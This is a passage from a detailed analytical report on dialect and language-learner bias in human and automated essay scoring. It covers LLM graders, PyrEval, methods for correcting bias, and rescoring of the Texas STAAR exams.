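Comparability requires a common rule, but that rule need not favour standard English. Scores would be just as comparable if every rater ignored nonstandard verb endings as if every rater took off half a point for them.

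Some writing scholars object to the requirement that scorers agree. Aull (2024), in *Implications of Automated Scoring of Writing*, discusses a 2003 article by Michael Williamson, who pointed out that fluent adult readers normally take different things from the same text. Scoring instead requires "convergent reading". Aull would like to use differences between readers, human or machine, to explore writing instead of treating them as a fault to remove. That could work well for classroom feedback, but a university choosing between applicants still needs a score that doesn't depend on the reader.

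A fixed standard also has the advantage of predictability. Test takers know in advance what will lose them marks, teachers can teach the standard, and a candidate who disputes a score can point to the rule. A standard that varied with the writer's background would make all of this harder.

Some pupils have to do more work to prepare, though. A pupil who grew up with standard English already knows most of its rules, while a pupil who speaks another variety has to learn them as well as the subject. A test of standard English is meant to assess that learning, but for a science test it is extra work that only some pupils have to do.

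A fixed standard may also protect writers from raters' tastes. Kim and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Johnson and VanBrackle of a state writing examination, in which raters failed good and middling essays containing features of African American English more often than essays of the same quality containing other non-standard features.

This finding also weakens the premise, because the raters were working on an official examination and still treated one kind of departure more harshly than others. To protect writers, a rule has to state which departures count and how much each one lowers the score. Software could apply such a rule more evenly than people do. Aull mentions a 2010 argument that automated scoring could overcome raters' tendency to undervalue non-standard English, provided developers can isolate the relevant features and adjust for them.

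Raters don't always err in the same direction. In a 2016 study of science explanations that Kim and colleagues also describe, human raters scored answers with non-standard features more leniently than the machine did. A correction based on the 2012 result would have made those scores less accurate.

The last argument for scoring standard English is that admissions officers and employers often expect it, so a score that ignored it could mislead them about how others will receive a person's writing. A 2018 experiment found that readers considered news articles with many non-standard grammatical features less informative and less credible. Even specialists in dialect seem to accept that the standard is useful. The teaching method the expert panel recommended most often was code-switching, in which pupils learn to move between varieties to suit the situation.

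These expectations are a good reason to measure standard English where people will need it, but not to lower a science score. The readers in the experiment let grammar affect their judgement of how informative an article was, and scoring a science test the same way would repeat their mistake.

### The case for allowing variation

The strongest premise on this side is that dialects have their own rules. In *Nonstandard English and the Automated Scoring of Open-Ended Math Problems*, Siedahmed, Kodwani and colleagues describe four features of African American English, some of which also occur in other dialects.

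| Feature | Example | Standard English |
|---|---|---|
| Negative concord | "He didn't do no homework" | He didn't do any homework |
| Levelled agreement | "She want harder problems" | She wants harder problems |
| "Done" for "did" | "I done it this way" | I did it this way |
| Habitual "be" | "Sometimes they be $20" | Sometimes they are $20 |

Some of these rules express distinctions that standard English makes in other ways. "She busy" means she is busy now, while "She be busy" means she is busy all the time. A reader who reads "be" as a mistake misses part of the meaning.

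Even careful researchers can misread a dialect. Siedahmed and colleagues created standard versions of pupils' mathematics answers by replacing one dialect feature in each. One pupil wrote that "no one can't pay no more than" 12 dollars, which under negative concord means that nobody can pay more than that. In the researchers' standard version, anyone can pay more than 12 dollars, which reverses the answer.

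World Englishes raise the same issue on a larger scale. Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on standard American English, standard British English and eight other widely spoken varieties in *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, and found that the models defaulted to the standard varieties. Designers of international tests have to decide whether a form that is normal in Lagos or Singapore counts as an error, and a model without instructions on this will tend to treat it as one.

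A language variety doesn't merit credit on every test just because it has rules. French has rules too, but a French essay would score nothing on an English test. The fact that a dialect has rules refutes the idea that its speakers are careless or can't reason, but credit still depends on what the test is meant to measure.

A dialect is also hard to recognise from the text alone. A trained reader confirmed only 52 of the 143 likely examples of habitual "be" that Siedahmed and colleagues found in pupils' answers. Kim and colleagues found non-standard features in 122 science essays, 47 of which contained both features typical of African American English and features typical of English learners. Scorers applying a rule that excused dialect but penalised learners' errors would often have no sound basis for telling the two apart.

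Writers differ in their rhetorical traditions as well as their grammar. Suppose a writer presents three examples and states the claim they support only in the last paragraph. A scorer that has learned to associate high marks with an opening claim may give the essay a low mark for organisation, even if the argument is easy to follow. Aull points out that automated tools can reward long words and connecting words such as "however", and penalise sentence fragments or sentences that begin with "and", although none of these necessarily shows how well the writer has developed an idea. What counts as proper use of sources also depends partly on culture, so a plagiarism detector imposes one view of it.

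A testing programme can meet much of this objection by describing the kind of writing it wants. A scorer can fairly expect a position in the opening paragraph if the task asks for one there, but should otherwise accept any order that works. It is unclear how many points writers lose for rhetorical differences, because Aull argues from three earlier articles and does not measure the effect.

A rubric may reflect the habits of one group. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, Park and Han (2026) examined a 100-point Korean rubric with 16 criteria. Three students of Korean language and literature used it to score six student essays and 24 essays written by language models. The models' essays averaged 18.35 points more, and two criteria, spelling norms and a register suited to the genre, accounted for 8.19 of those points, or 45%. The models' essays received full marks for spelling in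 all 72 ratings and for register in 70.

Six student essays are too few to establish how large the gap usually is, and the raters helped write the rubric after learning which essays came from models. The result still shows how a rubric can give a large advantage to whoever has mastered its conventions, while the total score appears to reflect better writing in general. A school that means to teach spelling and register can defend that advantage, but it needs to be open about how much of the total depends on them.

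### What automation adds

Rare wordings are riskier under automated scoring because a scorer trained on common answers may have no similar example to rely on, while human raters can work out what an unfamiliar sentence means. Kim and colleagues quote a 2016 explanation by Liu and co-authors that two synonyms may receive different scores because only one was common in the training data. Misspellings and unusual grammar can cause the same problem.

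Such wordings are rare, so a scorer could reject all of them and its overall agreement with human raters would barely change, even if most came from one small group. More training examples should help, and Guo and colleagues found cause for concern only on the questions with the fewest answers from English learners.

General language models are trained on far more varied text, but they don't treat all varieties alike. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) warns that small differences in wording or even punctuation can change the score a model gives a short answer. In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025), models were less accurate on multiple-choice questions written in a non-standard dialect. On questions that a model had answered correctly in standard English, accuracy fell by 5 to 20 percentage points in Singaporean and African American English.

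Part of that fall would occur with any rewording, because rewording a question can turn a model's lucky guess into a wrong answer. Some of the models were small and are now old, and answering questions is a different task from scoring. But a model that misinterprets questions written in a dialect could also misinterpret answers written in it.

A preference for standard English can enter a model during training. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a program that rates draft replies so that the language model learns to produce the kind people prefer. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models' ratings of matched texts in African American and White mainstream English. The reward models often rated the mainstream version higher, and they matched human preferences about 4% less accurately on the texts in African American English.

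Language models show a similar preference when they write. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open-weight models and found that they favoured standard continuations even when the preceding text was in African American English. Negative concord was among the strongest triggers, although Siedahmed and colleagues had expected models to handle it well because it is common in many dialects and languages. Developers can't safely guess which features will cause trouble, so they have to test them.

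Writers also adapt to a scorer once they learn what earns marks. They may memorise shell text or avoid unusual choices that a human reader would have enjoyed. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), researchers turned the nine-part rubric of an Estonian school-leaving examination into writing advice, which GPT-4.1 followed to produce 20 essays. When GPT-4.1 graded them, 19 received the maximum of 27 points and the other lost one point for spelling. The result suggests that conforming to the rubric can be enough for full marks, although GPT-4.1 may have favoured its own style because it both wrote and graded the essays.

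Some forms of gaming are easier to prevent. *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (2026) tested a language-model scorer on short written answers about how to handle a situation. Repeating large passages, which had often raised scores from older systems, lowered the score on average, and off-topic answers lost many points. Scorers like this one don't reward padding, but they may still reward writing that sounds conventional.

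Human judgement may shift too. Aull suggests that raters who have to agree with a machine learn to score as it does. If that happened, agreement between the raters and the machine would rise even as both became worse at recognising good writing that breaks the usual pattern.

### Changing the style and keeping the content

Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether style affects a score that should depend only on content. They wrote good answers to 20 mathematics questions, 20 programming tasks and 20 essay questions. They then rewrote each answer with grammar errors, in informal language (one mathematics answer ended "just divide by 2 and boom x = 4"), and with phrasing typical of non-native speakers, producing three new versions of each.

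Two open-weight models from 2024, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, scored all the answers from 1 to 10. The prompt included an instruction not to penalise grammar, spelling, punctuation, writing style, informal language or non-standard English, but essays still lost points.

| Change to the essay | Llama, points lost | Llama, d | Qwen, points lost | Qwen, d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 4.25 | 1.20 | 2.29 |
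| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 2.30 | 0.90 | 2.92 |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 1.19 | 0.30 | 0.64 |

All six differences were statistically significant. Mathematics and programming scores barely changed. The only significant result in those 12 comparisons was a loss of 0.40 points when Qwen scored mathematics answers with non-native phrasing, which could easily be due to chance.

The values of d look enormous beside the limit of 0.10 in the 2012 thresholds, but they measure something different. The published figures fit this formula:

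d = average points lost ÷ standard deviation of the points lost

A standardised mean difference divides by the spread of the scores, but this d divides by the spread of the penalties, so it is large when nearly every essay loses the same amount. The figures imply that at least 16 of the 20 essays lost exactly two points for informal language under Llama, and that six lost one point for grammar errors under Qwen while the other 14 lost nothing. The points lost are a better guide to the harm, and two points out of ten is a serious penalty.

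The rubric in the prompt did not permit any of this. Its top score was for a "perfectly correct and complete" answer, and the instructions ruled out deductions for style. Other rubrics would permit some of it. A rubric like the Korean one, which gives marks for a suitable register, would justify a lower score for an essay full of slang, and a GRE rater could take grammar errors into account.

It is less certain that the models were reacting only to style. A casual rewrite of an argument can easily lose a qualification or make a reason less precise, whereas an informal rewrite of an equation still contains the equation. Jadhav and colleagues wrote the answers and assigned the reference scores themselves, and nobody independently checked that the content stayed the same. The grammar errors probably changed the content least, so the losses of 0.60 and 0.30 are the clearest evidence of a penalty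 for form alone.

The study also found that the penalty persisted despite instructions to ignore style. The researchers never ran the prompt without those instructions, so it is unclear whether they reduced the penalty. Human raters did not score the rewritten essays under the same instructions, so they might have been just as susceptible. The safest conclusion is that a score labelled "content only" can still reflect style.

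### A scorer built to ignore grammar

PyrEval takes a different approach from a prompted model. It checks which scientific ideas an explanation contains and has no measure of grammar. Kim and colleagues used it with 307 American eighth graders, aged about 13 or 14, who explained the physics of a roller coaster they had designed. It works in the following steps:

1. The developers build a model of the expected content from a small set of reference essays, giving more weight to ideas that more of the essays contain.
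2. The program splits a pupil's sentences into segments and turns each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. It compares each segment with the reference statements of each idea, using a measure called cosine similarity, on which values closer to 1 mean more similar meanings.
4. An idea can count as present only if the similarity is at least 0.5. The pupil gets one point for each of six main ideas, such as "the greater the height the greater the potential energy".

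These steps do not count errors, but unusual grammar could still lower a score by changing the numbers in step 2. The researchers reduced this risk by using earlier pupils' essays, including some with non-standard grammar, to build the reference model.

They then checked by hand the 122 first drafts that contained at least one non-standard feature. Where a sentence contained both a main idea and such a feature, PyrEval found the idea 90% of the time. There was no discrepancy in 105 of the essays. In nearly all the other essays, PyrEval had credited the idea to a different sentence, so the pupil still got the point.

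Kim and colleagues conclude that PyrEval never penalised a pupil for non-standard features, but one case leaves room for doubt. Describing a closed system, a pupil wrote "The law conservation of energy states energy can't be gained or lost". The similarity was 0.49, just too low to count, and the missing "of" may have kept it below the threshold. Rerunning the sentence with the word restored would have settled the question. The researchers also did not hand-check the 185 essays without non-standard features, so the 90% has no comparison figure.

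In *The Impact of Middle School Students' Writing Quality*, Gnesdilow, Dey and colleagues checked PyrEval's judgements on first and revised drafts by 60 pupils and found that about a quarter were wrong. This doesn't contradict the 90%, because these errors also include ideas that PyrEval credited but the pupil had not expressed.

Gnesdilow and colleagues found that eight measures of the writing, including sentence length and cohesion, did not significantly predict how many errors PyrEval made. This is encouraging, but with only 60 essays in each analysis, the study could have missed a moderate effect. It also counted undeserved credit and missed ideas together as errors. If PyrEval missed ideas in awkward essays and gave too much credit to fluent ones, both kinds could have the same number of errors even though the awkward essays lost points.

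PyrEval does not evaluate numbers, although the pupils had to support their explanations with data from their experiments. It checks only for expected ideas, so it avoids judging style but also misses good ideas that are not in the reference model.

### African American English in mathematics answers

Siedahmed and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o penalises dialect in real pupils' work. They collected 394 mathematics answers, each with one of the four features in the earlier table, from 75 schools chosen because many of their pupils were African American. GPT-4o scored each original answer and its standardised version from 0 to 4.

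Standardising one feature did not significantly change scores. The original answers averaged 0.02 points lower, with a margin of error of about 0.11. This rules out a large penalty for a single feature, but many of the standardised answers still contained other dialect features, misspellings or missing punctuation. If GPT-4o's scores depended on an answer's overall impression, changing one word would hardly affect them.

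A second prompt described the four features and told GPT-4o not to grade on them. Scores rose by 0.34 points for the original answers and by 0.26 for the standardised ones. The researchers see this as a sign that such instructions can reduce bias, but a more lenient rubric is a simpler explanation for most of the rise. The first prompt required a complete explanation for full marks, while the second, as printed, required only complete and correct work. This change would raise scores for both sets of answers, so only the extra 0.08 points for the original answers could reflect dialect. The researchers did not report whether that difference was significant.

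The results for essays are less reassuring. Siedahmed and colleagues summarise two 2025 studies in which researchers added features of African American English to an essay. GPT-4's scores were slightly less biased than those of human raters, but its feedback often singled out sentences with dialect features and misidentified their parts of speech. Telling GPT-4 about the dialect and asking it to treat the essay as though the pupil had been told to write in their own voice reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

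The scoring method may also affect dialect bias. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) asked models to judge the writers of tweets in standard and African American English on traits such as professionalism. Bias against the African American English tweets was stronger when a model compared two tweets directly than when it judged each alone, and stating the dialect often made it stronger still. Judging a tweet's writer differs from scoring a school essay, but the result is a reason for caution in any programme that scores essays by asking a model which of two is better. It also suggests that naming a dialect without a clear instruction to disregard it could do harm.

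### Separate scores for content and language

Scoring content and language separately would resolve much of the conflict. The science test could report only the content score, the proficiency test would keep its language score, and an essay test could report both. A pupil who wrote "the cart go down the hill" would lose language marks only if the test was partly meant to measure standard English, and would lose them only once.

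Separate scores also show where a difference in totals comes from. In the Korean study, the models' essays had higher totals, and the separate scores showed that nearly half of the difference came from spelling and register. A university could decide that it cares about the rest of the difference.

The conflict returns whenever a programme combines separate scores for content and language. Suppose one writer gets 5 for content and 3 for language, and another gets 3 and 5. With equal weights, both average 4. If content counts for 70%, the first writer gets 4.4 and the second 3.6. Statistical methods can't determine the right weighting, because it depends on how much standard English should matter for the decision. Separate scores at least require the programme to set the weights openly, whereas a holistic score depends on the unstated weighting of each rater or model.

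Separate scores for content and language also help only if language doesn't affect the content score. Jadhav and colleagues' results suggest that a prompted model may let style affect the content score even when told not to. A programme can check for this by correcting the grammar in a sample of answers without changing their meaning, then scoring both versions. If the content score rises, the two scores are not independent. A scorer like PyrEval should do better on this check, but it is better suited to questions with a known set of expected ideas than to open arguments, where the quality of the reasoning also matters.

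The language score still needs a list of what counts as an error, and the expert panel disagreed most about what belongs on it. A label such as "control of standard written English" would make clear that a low score is not a judgement on the writer's language in general. It would not help when grammar carries part of the content. If a pupil writes "they be $20" to mean that the price is usually 20 dollars, a scorer that doesn't know this use of "be" may mark down the grammar and also miss the meaning "usually", so the pupil loses marks for both language and content.

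## Ways to correct a biased scorer

Developers who find that a scorer treats a group unfairly can change the responses it is trained on, change how it is trained, adjust its scores afterwards, or have people rescore some responses. Most of these corrections use human scores as the target, so they bring the machine's scores closer to the raters' scores whether or not the raters are fair.

The right correction depends on what caused the apparent bias. In the simulation by Loukina and colleagues, the noisier scorer looked biased against German speakers but wasn't. It scored responses that deserved a 1 about 0.35 standard deviations too high and those that deserved a 4 about 0.29 too low. More training examples of very weak and very strong responses, whatever the speakers' first language, might help a scorer like this.

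### Changing the training responses

Training minimizes a scorer's average error, so rare kinds of response have little influence on the scorer. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *BRIDGE the Gap* that on a typical question in California's eighth-grade science test, less than 1% of the responses were from English learners and earned full marks.

The simplest remedy is to train the scorer on equal numbers of answers from each group. But when Guo and colleagues did this on questions with few answers by English learners, the score gap between learners and other pupils fell well below the gap in the human scores, so balancing probably replaced one error with another. Balancing also helps only if a shortage of examples caused the bias. Gayed's model did not give higher scores to languages with more training essays, so equal numbers might have changed little there.

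Leaving a group out of the training data altogether is riskier. *Fairness in Automated Essay Scoring* (Schaller et al., 2024) compared several kinds of scorer on German learner essays. Training only on pupils of higher or lower cognitive ability produced no measurable bias, but accuracy was very low for pupils unlike those in the training set.

Developers can also add responses of the rare kind. Wang and colleagues simulated a shortage by training BERT on about 1,400 answers to each of five science questions. Only about 5 to 25 of the answers to each question were by English learners with full marks. They then added 20 more, using real answers, copies of existing ones, paraphrases by GPT-4o, or artificial answers made with their own method, BRIDGE:

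1. Take the scientific content of a fluent pupil's answer that earned full marks.
2. Have GPT-4o express it in the style of a real answer by an English learner.
3. Discard any result that a second model recognises as artificial.
4. Add the rest to the training set with full marks.

Without added answers, BERT widened the gap between the groups' shares of full marks. The table averages the results for the five questions.

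| Answers added | Increase in the gap (percentage points) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.19 | 91.2% |
| Real | 0.90 | 91.2% |
| Copies | 1.17 | 91.4% |
| Paraphrases | 1.31 | 91.2% |
| BRIDGE | 0.67 | 91.2% |

Copies and paraphrases did little because they contained few new wordings. BRIDGE barely reduced accuracy, but the bias it corrected was already small, and the gap grew slightly on one of the five questions.

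Surprisingly, artificial answers worked better than real ones. Wang and colleagues think the artificial answers were better for training the scorer to separate content from style. But GPT-4o may also have exaggerated the English learners' style, and the scorer may have begun to reward the style itself. The gap would then shrink partly because weaker answers by English learners got full marks they had not earned. This can't be distinguished from a real correction by looking only at the average gap.

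The method also assumes that style doesn't affect the deserved score. That is reasonable in science, but a top TOEFL essay rewritten with a learner's errors would no longer deserve its score.

Badola and colleagues had GPT-4 and GPT-4o guess the racial group of PERSUADE writers and then write whole essays in their style. Each new essay got the score of the essays it imitated. The researchers added the essays modelled on Asian, Black, Hispanic and other minority writers to the training set of their DeBERTa scorer, keeping essays that followed a correct guess separate from those that followed a wrong one.

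| Essays added | Number | QWK | SMD, all pupils | SMD, white pupils | SMD, lowest to highest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.826 | +0.15 | +0.15 | +0.15 to +0.18 |
| GPT-4, right guess | about 1,250 | 0.826 | +0.03 | +0.03 | +0.02 to +0.05 |
| GPT-4, wrong guess | about 2,760 | 0.829 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.02 to +0.02 |
| GPT-4o, right guess | about 1,180 | 0.825 | +0.06 | +0.08 | +0.02 to +0.09 |
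| GPT-4o, wrong guess | about 3,030 | 0.833 | +0.03 | +0.05 | 0.00 to +0.06 |

Essays with wrong guesses helped at least as much as those with right ones. This is less surprising because the scorer never saw the guesses, and the sets with wrong guesses were more than twice as large.

The main change after adding the essays was that the scorer stopped giving everyone scores that were too high, which subtracting a constant would also have achieved. The added essays don't seem to have corrected racial bias. The SMD for white pupils fell about as much as the SMDs for other groups, although the researchers added no essays modelled on white pupils' writing, and the groups ended up at least as far apart as before. Badola and colleagues say they don't know why adding the essays lowered the scores. They also used the same 2,000 essays to choose the best version of each scorer and to report its results,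 and only 98 of those were by Asian pupils, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

### Changing how the scorer learns

In a feature-based engine, developers can remove measurements that stand in for group membership. When Loukina and colleagues did this with their speech engine, they halved the conditional score difference but lost some accuracy. Japanese speakers still had an SMD of −0.18, compared with −0.26 before.

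The rubric is a better basis than a percentage for deciding whether to drop a measurement. If the rubric doesn't mention length, developers can drop a measurement that mostly reflects length, even if it predicts scores well. If the rubric mentions grammar, a grammar measurement that differs between groups may still be accurate, so developers should check whether it detects real errors before discarding it.

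Another option is to use only general features, such as readability and the number of grammatical errors, rather than wording specific to one topic. *Unveiling the Tapestry of Automated Essay Scoring* compared nine scorers on 12 PERSUADE topics. The most accurate, a version of BERT trained on each topic separately, had an average QWK of 0.81 and showed significant bias by family income on three topics. The best scorer limited to general features had a QWK of 0.74 and showed such bias on one. Using only general features therefore meant a substantial loss of accuracy for an uncertain gain in fairness, especially since the three findings of bias came from comparing essays with the same human score, and errors in human scores can create false gaps.

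A fine-tuned language model has no list of features to prune, so developers have to change its training. Fan and Yun compared three main ways of doing this:

- Reweighting makes each error on an English learner's essay count more, here about 6.5 times as much.
- Adversarial training adds a second model that tries to guess the writer's group from the scorer's internal numbers, and rewards the scorer for making the guess fail.
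- Matched pairs teach the scorer to represent equally good essays from different groups in similar ways.

For the third method, each essay gets a match from the other group with nearly the same human score, and a contrasting essay whose score differs by at least a fifth of the scale. The scorer turns each essay into a list of numbers, and training reduces this quantity:

loss = the larger of 0 and (distance to the match − distance to the contrasting essay + 1)

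The loss is zero when the match is closer than the contrasting essay by at least 1. The researchers then train a new final layer to produce scores. The table shows the gap between native speakers and English learners among essays with high human scores, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | QWK | Gap | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.728 | 0.103 | – |
| Reweighting | 0.732 | 0.094 | 9% |
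| Adversarial training | 0.701 | 0.071 | 31% |
| Matched pairs | 0.756 | 0.062 | 40% |

Adversarial training probably lost accuracy because the groups differ in proficiency, so hiding the group also hides some of the quality.

Matched pairs appear to improve both fairness and accuracy, but this is hard to judge because the study combined two essay collections. Matching essays across the collections may have trained the scorer to reconcile two rubrics rather than to ignore a writer's background. The method also lowered scores overall by about 0.03, which would need a separate correction.

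A more direct approach is to penalise group differences during training. Yao, Haberman and Zhang (2019), in *Penalized Best Linear Prediction of True Test Scores*, proposed a penalty of this kind to make predictions of true scores behave more alike across groups. A simplified version chooses the scorer with the smallest value of:

average squared error + penalty weight × sum of the squared average errors of the groups

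Suppose one set of weights has an average squared error of 0.30 and scores group A 0.15 too high and group B 0.15 too low. Another has an average squared error of 0.32 but scores group A only 0.05 too high and group B only 0.05 too low. With no penalty, the first set is chosen. With a penalty weight of 1, the totals are 0.345 and 0.325, so the second is chosen. It applies the same formula to everyone and is slightly less accurate overall.

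This penalty can backfire when the scorer is noisy. Noise lowers a strong group's average score, and the easiest way to raise it may be to reward features that identify the group. Loukina and colleagues describe this as learning to "hold the thumb on the scale". Developers who use such a penalty should therefore also check whether people of equal proficiency get similar scores across groups.

There are fewer ways to correct a prompted model, because the tester usually changes only its instructions and examples. The Hechinger Report suggested that GPT-4o might treat Asian American pupils more fairly if told to award more 6s. Burleigh and colleagues later found that GPT-4o awarded no 6s even after being told how often human raters gave them, which makes this doubtful.

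### Adjusting the scores afterwards

A testing programme can also correct the machine's scores without changing the scorer. People score a sample of responses, the programme calculates how far the machine's scores differ from the human scores on average, and it subtracts that difference from every machine score.

Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, recommend this for prompted language models. They tested five open-weight models, of which Llama 3.1 70B agreed best with human raters. On ELLIPSE, the collection written entirely by English learners, Llama scored cohesion 0.12 points too low, syntax 0.48 and grammar 1.04 when given only the names of the qualities and a scale from 1 to 5. A single offset for the whole essay would therefore overcorrect cohesion and undercorrect grammar.

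The offset also depends on the prompt. Adding the full rubric reduced Llama's harshness from 0.39 points to 0.05 on the school essays in ASAP 2.0, but on ELLIPSE it increased the shortfall for cohesion from 0.12 to 0.55. A programme that rewords its prompt has to remeasure its offsets.

Kucia and colleagues calculated how many human-scored essays it takes to detect an offset. They started with five and added five at a time until the 95% confidence interval for the average error excluded zero. The median was 5 to 10 essays, depending on the collection, but one very small offset took 1,460.

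Detecting an offset takes far fewer essays than measuring it well enough to correct it. If the errors on individual essays have a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the average error over five essays has a margin of roughly ±0.5 points. Narrowing the margin to ±0.1 takes about 140 essays. Measuring the difference between two groups that precisely takes about 280 essays from each group.

Kucia and colleagues did not test adding the same amount to every score, but arithmetic shows that this would leave the gap between groups unchanged. On PERSUADE's independent essays, GPT-4o averaged 0.9 points below human raters for all pupils and 1.1 below for Asian American pupils. Adding 0.9 to every score would correct the overall average but leave Asian American pupils an average of 0.2 points below the human ratings.

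Stretching a compressed scale can reduce that kind of shortfall:

corrected score = human average + stretch × (machine score − machine average)

Stretching the scores by a factor of 1.5 moves an essay from one point above the machine's average to 1.5 points above the human average. This restores points to strong essays from every group and still gives identical essays identical scores. But it also makes the machine's random errors 50% larger, and it doesn't correct the scores of a group whose essays the machine ranks too low.

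### Adding points for one group

Adding the same number of points to every score in a group can correct the group's average but leave individual scores wrong. Suppose every essay in group B deserves a 3.5, but the scorer takes off 0.4 points too many when an essay lacks articles, and half of the group's essays have this problem. The group's scores are then 0.2 points too low on average. If the programme adds 0.2 to every score, the average is correct, but the essays that lack articles get 3.3 and the others get 3.7.

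| Writer | Machine score | After adding 0.2 to group B | After removing the excess penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group B, articles missing | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| Group B, articles present | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Group A, articles missing | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| Group A, articles present | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The adjustment restores only half of what the harmed group B writers lost, and it gives the same amount to group B writers who lost nothing. Group A writers with the same problem get no help. Identical essays from the two groups now receive different scores, but because group B's SMD is zero, a routine check would find no problem.

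There is a serious case for adjusting scores by group when the machine doesn't receive the whole response. In a speaking test, a speech recogniser might make more mistakes with one accent, and so produce the same poor transcript for a good speaker with that accent as for a weak speaker without it. Taking first language into account could bring the scores closer to what the speakers deserved, and someone who lost points to a faulty recogniser may reasonably object to waiting for developers to improve it.

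Even here the adjustment is crude, because accents vary within a language group and speakers whose words the recogniser transcribed accurately would gain points they didn't need. Sending recordings with doubtful transcripts to human raters would more directly help those it transcribed badly, whatever their first language.

The evidence that scoring groups differently improves accuracy is also weak so far. Loukina and colleagues trained a separate model for each first language. These models were barely more accurate than the common one, and the SMD for German speakers rose from +0.08 to +0.35.

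Awarding bonus points by group has other problems. Test takers usually report their own first language, so a known bonus would tempt people to misreport it. Someone who grew up with two languages may not fit clearly into either group. A pupil who masters English and loses English-learner status would also lose the bonus, and might then score lower for equally good work. If the scorer only looked biased because of rating error, the bonus would make its scores unfair.

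Testing programmes must normally apply the same scoring rules to everyone, but they can still use group data to compare scorers, find a faulty measurement or set a penalty during training. They can then score everyone with one scorer that never receives a test-taker's group. Identical responses will get identical scores, provided the scorer is consistent from run to run.

Some people object that choosing a scorer for its effect on groups is a form of group preference. This objection is strong if the programme picks a less accurate scorer merely to bring group averages closer together. It is much weaker if the programme removes a penalty that the rubric never authorised, because this benefits everyone who would have received the penalty, whatever their group. Developers might never have noticed the penalty without group data.

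### What a check score catches

A check score, such as e-rater's on the GRE, can only send an essay to another human rater, but that rater's score can change the result. In the following cases, the essay deserves a 4, and the test uses a second human rater if the first human score and the machine score differ by at least a point, then averages the two human scores.

| What goes wrong | First human | Machine | What happens |
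|---|---|---|---|
| The rater makes a slip | 2 | 4 | A second rater gives a 4, and the result rises to 3 |
| The machine misreads the essay | 4 | 2 | A second rater gives a 4, and the result stays at 4 |
| Both apply the same unfair penalty | 3 | 3 | Nothing, and the result stays at 3 |
| The rater is fair, but the machine and most other raters are not | 4 | 3 | A second rater gives a 3, and the result falls to 3.5 |

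The check works well against errors that the rater and the machine make independently. It misses a penalty they share because it measures only disagreement, and a machine trained on human scores may well have learned the raters' habits. Guo and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wilson and Huang in which an automated scorer had no distinct bias against English learners but reproduced the biases in human scores. A check can even move a fair rater's score toward a common prejudice, as the last row shows.

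If similarly trained raters all penalise an error too heavily, having more of them read the essays won't reveal the bias. A programme needs to change the suspected cause and compare the scores. For example, it could correct only the missing articles ("a", "an" and "the") in a sample of essays and have different raters score the original and corrected versions. If the corrected essays gain more than the rubric allows, both the raters' training and the machine need to change.

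### Sending unusual responses to people

When the machine supplies most of the reported scores, a programme can still send people the responses it is least likely to score well, as Texas does with some of its pupils' answers. There are several possible signals:

- The machine gives two scores almost equal probability.
- The response is unlike anything in the training set.
- The response is very short, off-topic or in another language.
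- The speech recogniser returns an empty or doubtful transcript.

The second signal, an answer's distance from the training examples, is useful for groups with little training data. If a machine confidently gives a low score to a correct explanation in unfamiliar words, a confidence measure would not flag the answer, but a distance measure might. Neither will flag an ordinary-looking response that the machine has learned to penalise, so the random sample is still necessary.

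This kind of routing may affect groups unequally. Wang and colleagues found that when a simple classifier was given two randomly chosen answers with the same score, one from an English learner and one from another pupil, it could identify the learner's answer about 80% of the time. A filter for unusual wording is therefore likely to send a larger share of learners' answers than of other pupils' answers to human scorers.

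Sending more of learners' answers to human scorers is an advantage if people understand those answers better, but human and machine scores must then be on the same scale. Suppose the machine scores everyone 0.2 points lower than people do, and the programme sends 30% of learners' answers and 10% of other pupils' answers to human scorers. Learners then lose an average of 0.14 points and other pupils 0.18, a difference unrelated to the quality of their work. Correcting the machine's offset first would remove that difference.

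## Audits, rescoring and rules in operating tests

Texas uses these safeguards on a very large scale. Its STAAR examinations test pupils in reading, science and other subjects, and an automated engine has scored most of the written answers since December 2023. In spring 2024, the engine scored 9.7 million responses on the reading and writing tests alone.

The STAAR scoring engine measures features of writing quality, such as spelling and sentence variety, and features of meaning. The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) describes training the engine on students' answers to trial questions to emulate human scoring. In 2026 the agency told The Austin Chronicle that the training uses 3,000 human-scored essays. An essay can earn up to 6 points for its ideas and 4 for language conventions.

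People score at least a quarter of the responses without seeing the engine's score, and their score replaces it. In spring 2024 they scored 28%. About a third of those responses were a random sample, and most of the rest went to people because the engine's confidence rating was low.

State officials told The Texas Tribune (2024) that the engine would not learn from one response to the next and would always follow its original programming. Although the engine doesn't change by itself, its developers retrained every model a few days after spring 2024 testing ended, using human scores from that same test, according to the Texas Education Agency's report. They then rescored all the responses. A check of the original models would therefore not have covered the ones that produced the final scores.

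### What the rescoring figures can show

A Texas district or parent who doubts a score can ask for a person to rescore the response. Menchaca (2026) reports in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* that requests to rescore reading responses rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in spring 2026. The 2026 reviews raised more than 13,300 scores, of which 58% had originally been given by a computer and 42% by a person.

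These figures don't show whether the engine is more or less accurate than people. Computers score about three-quarters of all responses, so their 58% is less than their share, but people score the hardest responses and districts choose what to submit. Comparing error rates would require knowing how many of the 64,489 responses each had scored, which the published figures leave out. The table shows how the comparison changes with that number.

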